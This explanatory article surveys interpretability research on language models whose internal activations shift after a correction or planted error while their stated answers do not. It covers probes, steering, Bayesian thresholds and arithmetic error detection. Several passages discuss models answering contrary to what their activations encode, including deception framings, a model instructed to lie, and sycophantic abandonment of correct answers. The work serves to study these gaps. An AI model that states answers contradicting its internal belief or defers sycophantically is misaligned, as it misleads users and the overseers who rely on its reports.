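# Internal belief updates that never reach a language model's stated answers

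## How a model's internal state and its answer can come apart

Researchers can study how a large language model treats a claim by asking it and recording its answer, or by recording its activations, the numbers it computes while producing that answer. The two mostly agree, but sometimes they differ. A model's activations can shift after a correction while its answer stays the same. A model can also switch to the answer a user wants while its activations still indicate that the answer is wrong. Either mismatch makes it harder to tell whether an argument has persuaded the model and to learn from its answers what information it holds.

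Llama-3.3-70B, a Meta model with public weights, answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France. Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, 2026) tested how its internal states change when the user first asserts a false answer, such as New York. They used 300 factual questions that the model could answer correctly without interference, and let it reason in writing before answering. They copied its internal states into a second run of the model, on a neutral prompt that elicits a description, and checked whether the description mentioned the true or the false answer. Their score is the share of internal states that yield the true answer minus the share that yield the false one. The median was 0.61 for the plain question and 0.21 after the false assertion. A harmless sentence such as "New York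 is a city" lowered it only to 0.49, so mentioning New York does not by itself explain the drop. The false assertion shifted the internal states substantially, though usually not enough to put the false answer ahead. In 64 percent of the runs where the model kept its original answer, its internal states had strongly encoded the false one, which left no trace in the output scores when the model chose its answer.

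The score measures how strongly the computation represents a candidate. A model has to represent New York even to reject it, so New York could score high in either case. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues report that only 0.23 percent of the descriptions mentioned a candidate in negated form. This is weaker evidence against the problem than it seems, because a prompt that elicits descriptions would rarely reveal a rejection.

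### From a prompt to an answer

Llama and nearly all its competitors are transformers, a design that allows a model's internal state to differ from its answer. The model first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 80 of them in Llama-3.3-70B. In each layer, attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a small network processes the vector at each token separately (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*). Many parallel units called attention heads carry out the attention step, and they take on specialised roles, according to the survey *Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (2024).

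Neither operation overwrites the vector. Each adds its result to what is already there, so if $h_\ell$ is the vector that enters layer $\ell$, then

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + \text{attention output} + \text{network output}.$$

This running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model compares the vector at the final token with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary. Each comparison yields a score (a logit), and the model converts the scores into probabilities. It picks a likely token, appends it to the prompt and repeats the process.

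Layers add to the residual stream and rarely erase from it, so information added by an early layer can remain there without any later layer using it. Information can also reach the output but be too weak to change the answer. If a correction cuts the probability of "Paris" from 95 percent to 60 and raises "New York" to 35, a model that always picks the most likely token still answers Paris. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) describes a threshold of this sort. Opposing advice easily swayed a model when its initial confidence was below a certain level, but above that level the model tended to stick with its choice.

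*Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024) tested Llama3-8B on prompts that conflicted with its parametric knowledge, meaning what it can recall from its weights when the prompt doesn't contradict it. The signal that a conflict existed peaked at layers 13 and 14, while the signal for whether the model would follow the prompt or its parametric knowledge kept improving until layer 16. This suggests that a model can detect a contradiction before it settles which source to follow.

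### Reading activations and changing them

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. Researchers run the model on statements they have labelled true or false, record the activation vector $h$ at one layer, and fit weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$ is near one for true statements and near zero for false ones. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between zero and one. They then test the probe on statements it was not trained on.

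The logit lens needs no training. It applies the model's own output step to the vector at a middle layer instead of the last one, which gives word probabilities. It works best once the vectors have begun to resemble those the output step normally receives, which tends to happen around the middle of the network. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues could predict the final answer in 73.6 percent of cases with the logit lens and in 90 percent with their own measure.

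Activation patching copies activations from one run of the model into another. If the second run's output moves toward that of the first, the copied activations carried something that affected the output.

Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations while the model is generating text. In the capital-of-France experiments, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues added a state that encoded the answer the model had not chosen. This shifted the balance between the two answers as intended in 67 to 85 percent of factual questions, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. With a slightly stronger push, the final answer flipped in 28 percent of cases, compared with about 5 percent for random noise of matched size. So their measure picks up something that affects the model's answers, at least some of the time.

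### Information that is present and information the model uses

A probe or a logit lens can show that a layer contains information, but not that the model uses it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) treats this as a general principle of method and recommends removing or altering the information to see whether later computations change as expected.

The distance between the two can be large. Okamoto and Sarti (2026), in *Encoded Early, Used Late*, had Llama-3.3-70B play both sides of 28 conversations between research partners, from high-school student to professor, who never stated their credentials. A probe could best identify the partner's level of expertise at layer 8, with 79 percent accuracy where guessing gives 25. Okamoto and Sarti then took pairs of conversations that differed in one speaker's expertise, added the difference in activations at a chosen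 layer, and measured how much of it arrived at the last one:

$$E = \frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{target}}}{p_{\text{source}} - p_{\text{target}}}$$

Here $p$ is a probe's confidence, at the last layer, that the partner has the expertise level of the source conversation. A value of one means the full difference reached the last layer. The value was 0.01 when the difference was added at layer 8 and 0.86 when it was added at layer 36. Some of that rise is due to the method, since a difference added late has fewer layers to pass through, and the result comes from one model on a small synthetic corpus. But the model's output shows the same pattern without any probe. Late patches changed about a third of the five most likely next tokens, while patches at layer 8 changed almost none.

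Truth probes have the same weakness. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe in Google's Gemma-2-9B while the model was instructed to answer falsely. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into separate features, to find which features the probe weighted most and which most affected the model's answer. Only about 12 percent overlapped. Removing overlapping features flipped up to 27 percent of the model's true-or-false answers. Removing the same number of features that only the probe weighted heavily flipped 6 percent, and removing the same number of random features flipped 1 percent. The flips did not restore honesty. In a count over 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and 4 changed the other way.

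Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, found a related mismatch in arithmetic, where probes detected planted errors almost perfectly but predicted no better than chance whether the final answer would be wrong. Conversely, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that in vision models that count objects, some middle-layer activations influenced the count even though a probe could barely decode it from them. A probe's failure to find information is therefore weak evidence that the information is absent.

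### Four possible outcomes

When a model receives new information, its internal belief and its stated answer can each change or stay the same. Llama's internal belief may have changed in response to the New York claim even though its stated answer did not. Gemma-3-27B shifted further under the same kind of false assertion. Its median score fell from 0.45 to −0.35, meaning the false answer now dominated, and runs with negative scores tended to end in the false answer.

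In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, 200 trivia questions and then simply asked it to answer again. The second request changed little. No wrong answers became right, and five right answers became wrong. P(True), the probability the model gives to its own answer being true, rose by 0.007.

The remaining combination, in which the answer changes but the internal belief does not, is harder to illustrate. *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) describes an experiment that planted a false instruction in a model's activations, so that it treated a plain request for a haiku as a request for a sonnet. After a specific correction, the model produced the haiku, but its written reasoning still reflected the planted belief. The example is approximate because written reasoning is only a proxy for activations.

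| | Stated answer stays | Stated answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Internal belief stays** | No effect: Qwen2.5-7B repeats itself when asked again | Compliant answer change: the haiku appears, the planted belief remains |
| **Internal belief changes** | Unexpressed update: Llama's lean toward Paris weakens, the answer is still Paris | Ordinary update: Gemma's lean flips to New York, and so does its answer |

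Answers alone cannot identify an unexpressed update, where a model's belief changes but its answer doesn't, or a compliant answer change, where the answer changes but the belief doesn't. *Certainty robustness* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, abandoned 93 correct answers when told only "You are wrong!", and its total correct fell from 131 to 49. This looks like sycophancy, deference to a user's stated view without new evidence, but nobody measured the model's activations, so some of the changes could reflect a real loss of confidence.

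Measuring activations does not automatically settle the matter either. In some of Tran's conversations, the model gave a wrong answer, the user rejected it and proposed another wrong one, and the model then either kept its answer or switched to a wrong one. P(True) then fell by 0.17 on average, suggesting that the model had lost confidence, while the score from a probe that Tran had trained to recognise correct answers rose by 0.27, suggesting that it had gained some. Tran concludes that the probe on this model tracks whichever answer the model keeps, true or false. This pattern held on unseen questions for only two of the models in the study. The choice of measure can therefore change which row of the table a conversation belongs in.

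### What "belief" can mean for a language model

*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) assesses beliefs through stated answers and actions such as tool calls, not through activations. An unexpressed update could then appear only as a mismatch between a model's words and its actions. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues define a belief functionally, as any internal representation that guides the model's response, whether or not the model treats it as true. Under this definition, Paris and New York are competing beliefs in the same run. The definition fits their steering results but is too broad for deciding whether a model has accepted a correction.

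Herrmann and Levinstein ask for more. They propose four criteria, each a matter of degree, for calling a representation belief-like.

Accuracy requires the representation to be right about questions on which the model ought to have true beliefs. A representation can easily meet this requirement by accident. Earlier work by the same two researchers examined probes that scored above 80 percent on common facts, and found that accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 percent once the test included negated sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France". The probes had learned something that merely coincided with truth in the original data.

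Coherence means that the representation should respect logic and stay the same when a statement is reworded. If it marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark the negation as false. Researchers can test this without knowing any right answers, but a representation of "most Westerners believe this" can pass much the same test as a representation of "this is true". Uniformity means that one method of decoding should work across subjects, such as cities and arithmetic. Herrmann and Levinstein saw weak evidence against uniformity in 2024, because the direction that separated true from false differed even between positive and negative statements about cities.

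The last criterion, use, requires the model to draw on the representation as it would a belief when producing its output. Their example is a model choosing what to carry in the rain. If an intervention shifts its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward false, and the model then recommends a newspaper instead, that is evidence of use. The test is harder to apply when nobody knows what the model is trying to do, because an honest system and a deceptive one would both do better with true beliefs but would behave quite differently.

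Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested language models against all four criteria, with probes on the residual stream and on single attention heads. The probes on single heads gave the strongest results. Large models did well on accuracy, and steering along the probes' directions reliably changed behaviour, which supports the use criterion. Training the probes on varied data gave directions consistent across domains. Coherence was only moderate, which is the main concern here because a user's objection also changes the wording in front of the model, and a measure sensitive to wording can change when the belief has not.

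These criteria apply to a belief at one moment. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how beliefs should cohere over a conversation, but to say that a model made an unexpressed update is to make a claim about its beliefs over time. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) shows how such a claim can be wrong. It discusses an experiment in which a model answers questions about a secret concept, and later readouts of that concept drift as the game goes on. The drift may mean that a belief changed, or equally that the model had never settled on a concept and each readout captured the one it favoured at the time. To rule out the second explanation, researchers need evidence that the belief existed before the new information arrived.

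One workable definition of an internal belief is a representation that tracks whether the model treats a claim as true and that affects what the model does. This definition doesn't depend on whether the model is conscious.

### An early warning against calling it lying

By 2023 several groups had reported that probes on a model's activations could judge facts slightly better than the model's own answers, and some described the mismatch as lying or deception. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) examined whether that description fits by comparing answers and probes in two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on three sets of questions. For example, a model could give "yes" a 70 percent probability when asked whether the musician Sting is a police officer, while a probe favoured "no". On CREAK, a set of true and false assertions, GPT-J's answers were right 50.4 percent of the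 time and the probe was right 71.0 percent of the time. On another set the difference was under one percentage point.

Liu and colleagues sorted disagreements between the probe and the model's answers by how confident each was. In what they call confabulation, the model is confidently wrong and the probe is uncertain. In "deception" (their quotation marks), the model is also confidently wrong, but the probe is confidently right. In heterogeneity, the probe is more accurate on some questions and the model's answers are more accurate on others. Only the CREAK dataset had a significant number of "deception" cases, and the probe was often wrong there too. On the other datasets, the probe, the model or both were uncertain in most disagreements. With GPT-J on science questions, averaging the probe's output with the model's gave 90.5 percent accuracy, compared with 88.6 percent for the probe alone,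 which suggests that each carried information the other lacked.

The comparison also favoured the probes because they had learned from many labelled examples, while the models answered without any. After fine-tuning on question-answer pairs, GPT2-XL's own answers beat the probe on two of the three sets.

GPT2-XL and GPT-J were not trained to please users, so the low count of "deception" is weak evidence about current assistants. The classification is still useful for describing how a model responds to a correction. If a probe's output shifts from confident to unsure while the model repeats its wrong answer at full confidence, Liu and colleagues would call this confabulation. The activations then contain no firm right answer to extract, which limits what probes can contribute to eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when its ordinary answers cannot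 be trusted.

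## Measuring whether an internal belief has moved

To show that a model's belief has moved, researchers need at least two readings of the same claim, one without the new information and one with it. A typical experiment has four steps:

1. Ask the model the question with nothing in the prompt that bears on the answer. Record the answer and an internal reading, such as a probe's output.
2. In a fresh run, put the new information before the same question ("The capital of France is New York") and record both again at the same point in the prompt.
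3. In a third run, replace the new information with a control text that mentions the same words without asserting an answer ("New York is a city").
4. Compare the movements. Only the part of the second run's movement that exceeds the third's counts as a response to the claim.

In the Llama experiment, the harmless sentence accounts for 0.12 of the 0.40 drop in the median score, which leaves 0.28 for the assertion itself.

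The linear probe that supplies the internal reading is often a logistic regression, which gives the claim a probability of

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Researchers choose $w$ and $b$ to minimise the average of $-[y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)]$ over labelled statements, where $y$ is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. This penalty is heaviest for confident mistakes. Rearranging the formula gives $\log\frac{p}{1-p} = w \cdot h + b$, so between two runs the probe's log-odds move by

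$$w \cdot (h_{\text{after}} - h_{\text{before}}).$$

The constant $b$ cancels, and any part of the change at right angles to $w$ contributes nothing. The probe thus reduces a change in thousands of numbers to movement along one line. Anything in the prompt that pushes the activations along that line will look like a change of belief, which is why the control text matters.

The same design works without access to activations. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) asked models for the probability of a hypothesis and then, in a separate call, for its probability given one more sentence. Each hypothesis came with one sentence that strengthened it and one that weakened it. For example, wet ground and open umbrellas suggest rain, but news of a water-splashing festival nearby should weaken that inference. In all 15 set-ups, which included OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, the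 probabilities moved in the right direction, by 16 to 29 percentage points on average.

Jhang also varied how the sentence was introduced, using either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". Hearsay produced movement that was 2 to 9 points smaller in 13 of the 15 set-ups, and in several it also made movement in the wrong direction more common. A user's correction is closer to hearsay than to an established fact, so a small update may be the proper response to it. Jhang's data specify only the correct direction of an update, so they can't settle how large it should be.

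Reported probabilities also cannot rise above 100 percent, so if a model starts there, a sentence that strengthens its belief will seem to have had no effect. Asking for five weighted estimates instead of one made such extreme answers rarer in every set-up, but it also shrank the measured movement in most of them.

### When a belief moves and the answer does not

Suppose a model's credence that the answer is Paris is 0.95, or odds of 19 to 1. It then receives a correction that would be ten times more likely if Paris were wrong than if it were right. Bayes' rule divides the odds by ten, which leaves 1.9 to 1, or a credence of about 0.66. If the model states whichever answer it finds more likely than not, it will say "Paris" both before and after the correction.

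A second, independent correction of the same strength lowers the odds to 0.19 to 1 (a credence of 0.16), and the answer changes. Someone who saw only the answers would conclude that the first correction had failed and the second had succeeded, even though both were equally strong evidence.

The simplest explanation of an unexpressed update is that the belief moved, but not far enough to change the model's stated answer. This explanation involves no concealment and no faulty connection between belief and output.

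Logarithms make the equal steps visible:

$$\log(\text{new odds}) = \log(\text{old odds}) + \log(\text{Bayes factor})$$

The Bayes factor is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false, here one tenth. Using natural logarithms, each correction lowers the model's log-odds for Paris by 2.30, from 2.94 to 0.64 and then to −1.66, but the credence falls by 0.29 and then by 0.50. Had the credence started at 0.999, the first correction would have lowered it only to 0.990, a change that is easy to dismiss as noise. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) therefore measures movement in log-odds as models see up to 16 pieces of evidence about a scientific hypothesis. This separates how far the evidence moved a model from where the model started.

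Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, showed Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 example exchanges in which an assistant answered yes-or-no questions in character, for instance as a psychopath. They measured how likely the model was to answer the next question in the same character. The probability rose slowly at first, then quickly around one half, and then levelled off. A formula that added the log prior odds to a term for the accumulated examples predicted the probabilities on held-out data with a correlation of 0.98. Activation steering shifted the whole curve, as if it had changed the model's starting odds. The experiments tested personas rather than facts, and each further example counted for less than the one before, but they show how gradually adding examples can produce a sudden change in behaviour.

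The Paris example also assumes that the model updates on the correction as much as Bayes' rule requires. Two beliefs with the same credence can differ in how much evidence it takes to move them, a property that *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) calls evidence weight.

Researchers don't need a probe to find an update that stops short of the threshold. The probabilities of the possible answers are enough. *Layer of Truth* (2025), which concerns false facts planted during training, measures belief as

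$$\Delta LL = \log p(y^{+} \mid x) - \log p(y^{-} \mid x),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y^{+}$ the correct answer and $y^{-}$ the false one. The sign gives the preferred answer and the size gives the strength of the preference. If the model's answer probabilities match its credence, $\Delta LL$ falls from 2.94 to 0.64 after the first correction and stays positive, so the update shows up although the answer is the same. Even without access to the probabilities, a researcher could ask the question many times with random sampling switched on. At a credence of 0.95 the model would name New York about once in 20 tries, and at 0.66 about once in three.

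In a different kind of case, the internal belief would cross the threshold, so that the activations favoured New York, while the model still gave "Paris" a probability of 0.95. $\Delta LL$ would not move, and only the activations could reveal the update. Something between the belief and the output would also have to keep the model from stating it. In 64 percent of Llama's resisted cases, New York was strongly encoded but not detectable in the final output scores. These cases come closer to this kind, but strong encoding doesn't establish that the model had come to favour New York. Researchers who report an unexpressed update without checking the answer probabilities can't tell which kind they have found.

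Evidence that a belief has crossed the threshold without appearing in the model's stated answers is only as reliable as the internal measure, because the researcher has to trust that measure over the answers.

### How truth probes respond to context

In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of whether probes respond to new information as a belief should. They used two sizes of Llama 2 and two versions of OLMo-7B, an open research model. Each test item paired a premise with a hypothesis, such as "Four children are playing in some water" and "The children are wet". A second set used school science questions.

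The researchers measured the model's internal belief in each hypothesis, first with the hypothesis alone and then after different versions of the premise. They labeled the premise correct in one version and incorrect in another. As controls, they replaced the premise with one from elsewhere or replaced its letters with random characters.

Relevant premises changed the probabilities that the probes assigned to hypotheses. On the science questions, one logistic-regression probe on Llama-2-7B gave hypotheses an average probability of 0.50 with no premise, 0.78 after supporting premises and 0.24 after contradicting ones. Schouten and colleagues had trained this probe only on hypotheses without premises, so it could not have learned to recognize a supporting premise. It classified 93 percent of the hypotheses correctly, compared with 80 percent for the model's output probabilities. The activations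 therefore contained information from the context that the output probabilities did not fully reflect.

The controls were less encouraging. Schouten and colleagues define the premise effect as

$$PE = p(\text{hypothesis after the affirmed premise}) - p(\text{hypothesis alone})$$

and express other movements as multiples of it. For the same probe, an unrelated premise moved the reading 0.90 times as far as the real one, and random characters moved it 1.04 times as far. These figures ignore the direction of movement. Irrelevant text can push one item up and another down, and the two cancel in an average, whereas relevant premises tend to push the right way. Averages over many items can therefore show a real effect even when a shift on a single item, or in a single conversation, means little. Training the probes with premises present roughly halved the response to irrelevant text, to about 0.43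 for random characters and 0.56 for unrelated premises in one of the best cases.

Some readings moved the wrong way. Denying that children are playing in water, for example, should not make it more likely that they are wet. Yet with the picture descriptions, another probe's average reading for hypotheses that follow from the premise was 0.50 without the premise, 0.67 when the prompt affirmed it, and 0.75 when the prompt called it incorrect.

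A model can coherently treat a premise in two ways. It can accept whatever the prompt asserts, or it can rely on its own assessment and ignore whether the prompt affirms or denies the premise. In the later layers, the instruction-trained version of OLMo leaned further toward accepting the assertion than the version without instruction training. A probe meant to detect whether an assistant represents a claim as true may therefore detect that the user asserted it instead.

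Schouten and colleagues also changed Llama-2-13B's activations directly, pushing the representation of affirmed premises toward "false" and then probing the hypotheses again. The probe's readings fell by up to about ten percentage points for hypotheses that followed from the premises and rose for hypotheses that contradicted them. The directions therefore carry part of the model's inference from one sentence to the next. Still, they conclude that current truth probes do not justify attributing beliefs to these models, because the readings lack coherence.

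They found that no layer seemed to hold a reading of the hypothesis that was both accurate and unaffected by the premise. In these models, a researcher could not recover the old belief from an early layer and the new one from a later layer of the same run, so the before-and-after design needs separate runs.

Context can also turn the direction that a probe relies on. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, had four models of 3 to 12 billion parameters write in support of a statement or against it, with and without a relevant passage. For each statement they subtracted the activations before a false completion from those before a true one. This gave one truth vector without the passage, $v_{nc}$, and one with it, $v_c$. The angle between them is

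$$\theta = \arccos\left(\frac{v_c \cdot v_{nc}}{\lVert v_c \rVert \, \lVert v_{nc} \rVert}\right).$$

The two vectors were nearly perpendicular in the early layers and closest in the middle layers, but they never coincided. Passages that contradicted the model's parametric knowledge turned the vector further than passages that agreed with it. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, contradicting passages turned it 13 to 22 degrees further than five kinds of random text, ranging from strings of characters to real passages paired with the wrong statements. Agreeing passages did not turn it significantly further than any of the five kinds of random text.

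If the vector separating true from false statements turns by an angle $\theta$ and keeps its length, a probe fixed on the old direction detects only $\cos\theta$ of the separation, or half at 60 degrees. A probe's confidence could then fall after a contradiction because the probe is misaligned, and this effect would be greatest on the kind of text used to test correction. Long conversations can even change what a direction represents.

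The angles didn't consistently track changes in the model's output probabilities either, and Adarsh and colleagues did not intervene on the activations. A large angle therefore doesn't prove that the model's belief changed much.

### Paris and New York in the same run

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues avoid the search for a general truth direction by following two named answers. Their score rests on a measure called Belief Dominance. Each vector $h_i^\ell$, from layer $\ell$ and token $i$ of the written reasoning, takes the place of "x" in the neutral prompt "Sure, I'll tell you about x", at several layers in turn, and the model continues the text each time. The indicator $\psi(h_i^\ell, b)$ is 1 if any of the continuations names the answer $b$, and 0 otherwise. Averaging over the whole text $g$ gives

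$$BD(g,b) = \frac{1}{|g| \cdot L}\sum_i \sum_\ell \psi(h_i^\ell, b),$$

where $|g|$ is the number of tokens and $L$ the number of layers. The difference $BD(g, \text{Paris}) - BD(g, \text{New York})$ is the score from the earlier experiments.

Suppose the reasoning yields 200 vectors, of which 130 produce a mention of Paris and 50 produce a mention of New York. One vector can count for both cities. The scores are 0.65 for Paris and 0.25 for New York, and the difference is 0.40.

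The size of the difference depends on which vectors are averaged. The published medians cover only the quarter or so of layers where the signal was strongest, and only tokens at which at least one of the two answers appeared. With all layers included, the false assertion still lowers Llama's median, but only from 0.28 to 0.10, and the score is not a measure of the model's degree of belief. The wording of the sentence that receives the vector mattered little, since scores from six other prompts correlated with the originals at 0.94 or higher.

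Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also compared matched prompts. Some attributed the false answer to the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* or an anonymous Reddit post. Others told the model to treat the user's input as authoritative, or to trust its own knowledge. One warned the model that its memory was unreliable but offered no alternative answer. The table gives the change in median score for each comparison. Negative numbers mean a shift away from the true answer.

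| Comparison | Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answer asserted, against merely mentioned | −0.69 | −0.28 | −0.31 |
| "Trust the user", against "trust yourself" | −0.48 | −0.14 | −0.04 |
| Encyclopaedia as source, against Reddit | −0.18 | −0.07 | −0.04 |
| Memory called unreliable, against the plain question | −0.03 | −0.05 | −0.03 |

The source effect is what we would expect of a belief, since an encyclopaedia is better evidence than an anonymous post. The effect of the instruction is harder to explain as a change in belief. An instruction to defer to the user is not evidence about the capital of France, yet it moved Gemma's score more than twice as far as changing the source did. Belief Dominance responds both to reasons for thinking an answer true and to reasons for giving it, so the score alone can't show whether the model was persuaded or was complying.

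A second task involved working out what a pronoun refers to, as in "The bee landed on the flower because it had pollen". Gemma and Llama also shifted in the expected directions on this task, by 0.03 to 0.13. The measure may partly explain the smaller effects, because both candidates already appear in the sentence and their representations are hard to separate.

In their steering experiments, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues added the vector for the unchosen answer at every tenth token of the reasoning and rescaled the result to its original length. They counted steering as successful when the gap between the two answers' output scores moved in the intended direction, whether or not the answer changed.

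On factual questions, steering Llama toward the true answer succeeded in 83.3 percent of cases, and steering it toward the false one succeeded in 75.5 percent. Gemma's rates were 66.7 and 85.4 percent, which fits its greater tendency to accept the false claim. On the pronoun task, rates ranged from 67.3 to 82.6 percent. Random noise of the same size moved Llama's scores in the intended direction in 53 percent of cases, and a vector unrelated to either answer did so in 42 percent, both close to chance.

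To test whether steering changed the answer only by changing the written reasoning, the researchers forced the model to reproduce its original reasoning word for word while they steered it. The answer still flipped in 19 percent of runs, so the internal states affect the answer independently of the written reasoning.

The answer depends on the model's instructions as well as the balance between the two candidates. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues defined a conflict score that is high when both candidates are strongly and about equally encoded. When they told Llama to put the user first, it adopted the false answer in 39 percent of low-conflict cases and 53 percent of high-conflict ones. When they told it to trust its own knowledge, the share fell from 11 percent in low-conflict cases to 7 percent in high-conflict ones.

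They then took cases in which Llama had given the true answer and injected vectors for both candidates, which raised the conflict without changing the text. The answer flipped in 10.3 percent of runs when the instruction favoured the user's claim and in 1.4 percent when it favoured the model's own knowledge. An instruction can therefore change the threshold in the Paris example, which is how much internal support an answer needs before the model states it.

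The models could also report a little about their own balance. After 30 labelled examples, Gemma and Llama classified the dominance of an answer as low, medium or high with 42 to 54 percent accuracy on the factual questions, where guessing gives 33. That is too inaccurate for asking the model to replace reading its activations. When the researchers injected a vector for the false answer, the share of cases in which Gemma rated that answer's dominance as high rose from 17 to 47 percent. But they had picked the vector with the same measure that defined the labels, so Gemma may have reported the injected content without any separate process for monitoring itself.

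The internal state and the answer usually agree. The dominance difference predicted the final answer in 90 percent of cases, compared with 72.8 percent for counting which candidate appeared more often in the written reasoning. A mismatch between the internal state and the answer is therefore an exception, and a claim of one needs evidence that the measure did not fail in that case.

The models often gave the true answer while the false one was still substantially encoded, but they tended to give the false answer only when the true one was barely encoded. New information can therefore gain considerable internal support before it changes the stated answer. On these factual questions, the model's original answer was right and the new claim was false, so it was correct to keep the original answer.

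## Contradictions that are registered inside and ignored in the answer

Ignoring a contradiction does more harm in a chain of calculations, where each step uses the previous result. Goel and colleagues built such chains to test whether a model's activations register an error in the earlier working, and whether that signal can predict or prevent a wrong final answer.

### Planted errors in arithmetic

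Goel and colleagues used a script to generate 500 problems of two to four steps, on topics such as percentages, rates and compound interest, and to calculate every intermediate result exactly. The model received each problem as a conversation in which it appeared to have already answered the earlier steps. The researchers kept one correct version of each problem and made 900 corrupted versions by replacing an earlier answer with a wrong value and recalculating the results that depended on it. This produced 1,400 worked problems, or traces.

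The planted errors came in five kinds. For a step that multiplies 6 by 4, an off-by-one error gives 25, a wrong operator gives 10, and a magnitude error gives 240. The other two kinds were a wrong unit, such as hours for minutes, and a percentage confused with its remainder, such as 70 percent for 30 percent.

A linear probe learned to tell clean contexts from corrupted ones. Goel and colleagues then tested whether the same probe's score, $s$, predicted failure, meaning that the model answered correctly after the clean context and wrongly after the corrupted one. They compared corrupted traces only with each other:

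$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{fail}} = \Pr[\,s(\text{failed}) > s(\text{not failed})\,]$$

The table gives both results for the five model variants. The last column shows how well the best of several measures of the model's output probabilities detected corruption. Guessing scores 0.5 throughout.

| Model | Probe detects corruption | Probe predicts failure | Output detects corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.985 | 0.49 | 0.574 |
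| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.993 | 0.53 | 0.622 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.994 | 0.51 | 0.587 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.990 | 0.47 | 0.637 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking mode | 0.989 | 0.50 | 0.694 |

Goel and colleagues trained the probe to separate corrupted contexts from clean ones, then used it to rank contexts that were all corrupted. A probe can separate the two kinds perfectly while giving every corrupted context a score near the maximum, so its scores need not distinguish the contexts that lead to failure. The result shows only that this probe does not predict failure, and a probe trained on failures might.

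The problems were also hard for these models, which solved only 23 to 31 percent of them without thinking mode, even with a clean context. A planted error lowered accuracy by at most 8 points. Under the published definition, problems that the model gets wrong both with and without the error count as "not failed", so that group mixes them with real recoveries.

The models' stated confidence was uninformative too. When Goel and colleagues asked for a confidence score from 0 to 10, the scores clustered at the two ends of the scale, and the model was wrong about as often at the top as at the bottom. The four variants without thinking mode never hedged in 258 traces each.

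Thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering, left the probe's accuracy almost unchanged. But the share of corrupted problems that Qwen3-4B solved fell from 27.9 to 1.2 percent. Its accuracy on clean problems also fell, from 29.1 to 12.8 percent, so thinking mode harmed performance on this task generally, and the drop on corrupted problems is weak evidence of how the model handles errors.

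Goel and colleagues preregistered the prediction that "persistence beats peak", meaning that a probe score that stayed high over many steps would predict failure better than its highest value. They measured persistence as the share of steps with a score above a threshold, and found that neither quantity separated failures from the rest in any model. The probe flagged 96 to 100 percent of corrupted traces, so persistence may have varied too little to predict anything.

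### Answers rescued and answers broken

Goel and colleagues also used the probe as an alarm. Whenever its score crossed the threshold, they intervened in one of three ways:

- Reprompting told the model to recheck its work.
- Replacing the prior step had the model regenerate the previous answer and continue from the new one.
- Branch-and-pick sampled four continuations and kept the one with the least error-like activations, according to the probe.

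On 65 corrupted traces with Qwen2.5-3B, reprompting corrected no wrong answers and made no right answers wrong. Replacing the prior step corrected 21 answers and made 16 wrong. Branch-and-pick corrected 4 and made 1 wrong. On Llama-3.1-8B, branch-and-pick corrected 4 and made none wrong.

Replacing the prior step helped mostly on traces with wrong units, where it corrected seven answers and made one correct answer wrong. Across the other four kinds of error, it corrected 14 answers and made 15 wrong. With only 9 to 16 traces of each kind, these differences are suggestive at best.

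After the replacement, the probe flagged only 32 to 39 percent of the traces, yet accuracy did not rise in proportion. Goel and colleagues take this as evidence that what the probe detects is not necessarily the immediate cause of the wrong answers. A simpler possibility is that the model, which wrote the replacement itself and is weak at this task, often swapped one wrong value for another that the probe did not flag. Neither explanation establishes whether the model uses the signal, because Goel and colleagues changed only the text, not the activations.

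### A recognised error or an odd-looking number

A probe could separate clean from corrupted contexts either because the model has computed that 6 times 4 is not 25 or because corrupted contexts contain unusual numbers. Only computing that the equation is wrong would be a step toward a changed belief.

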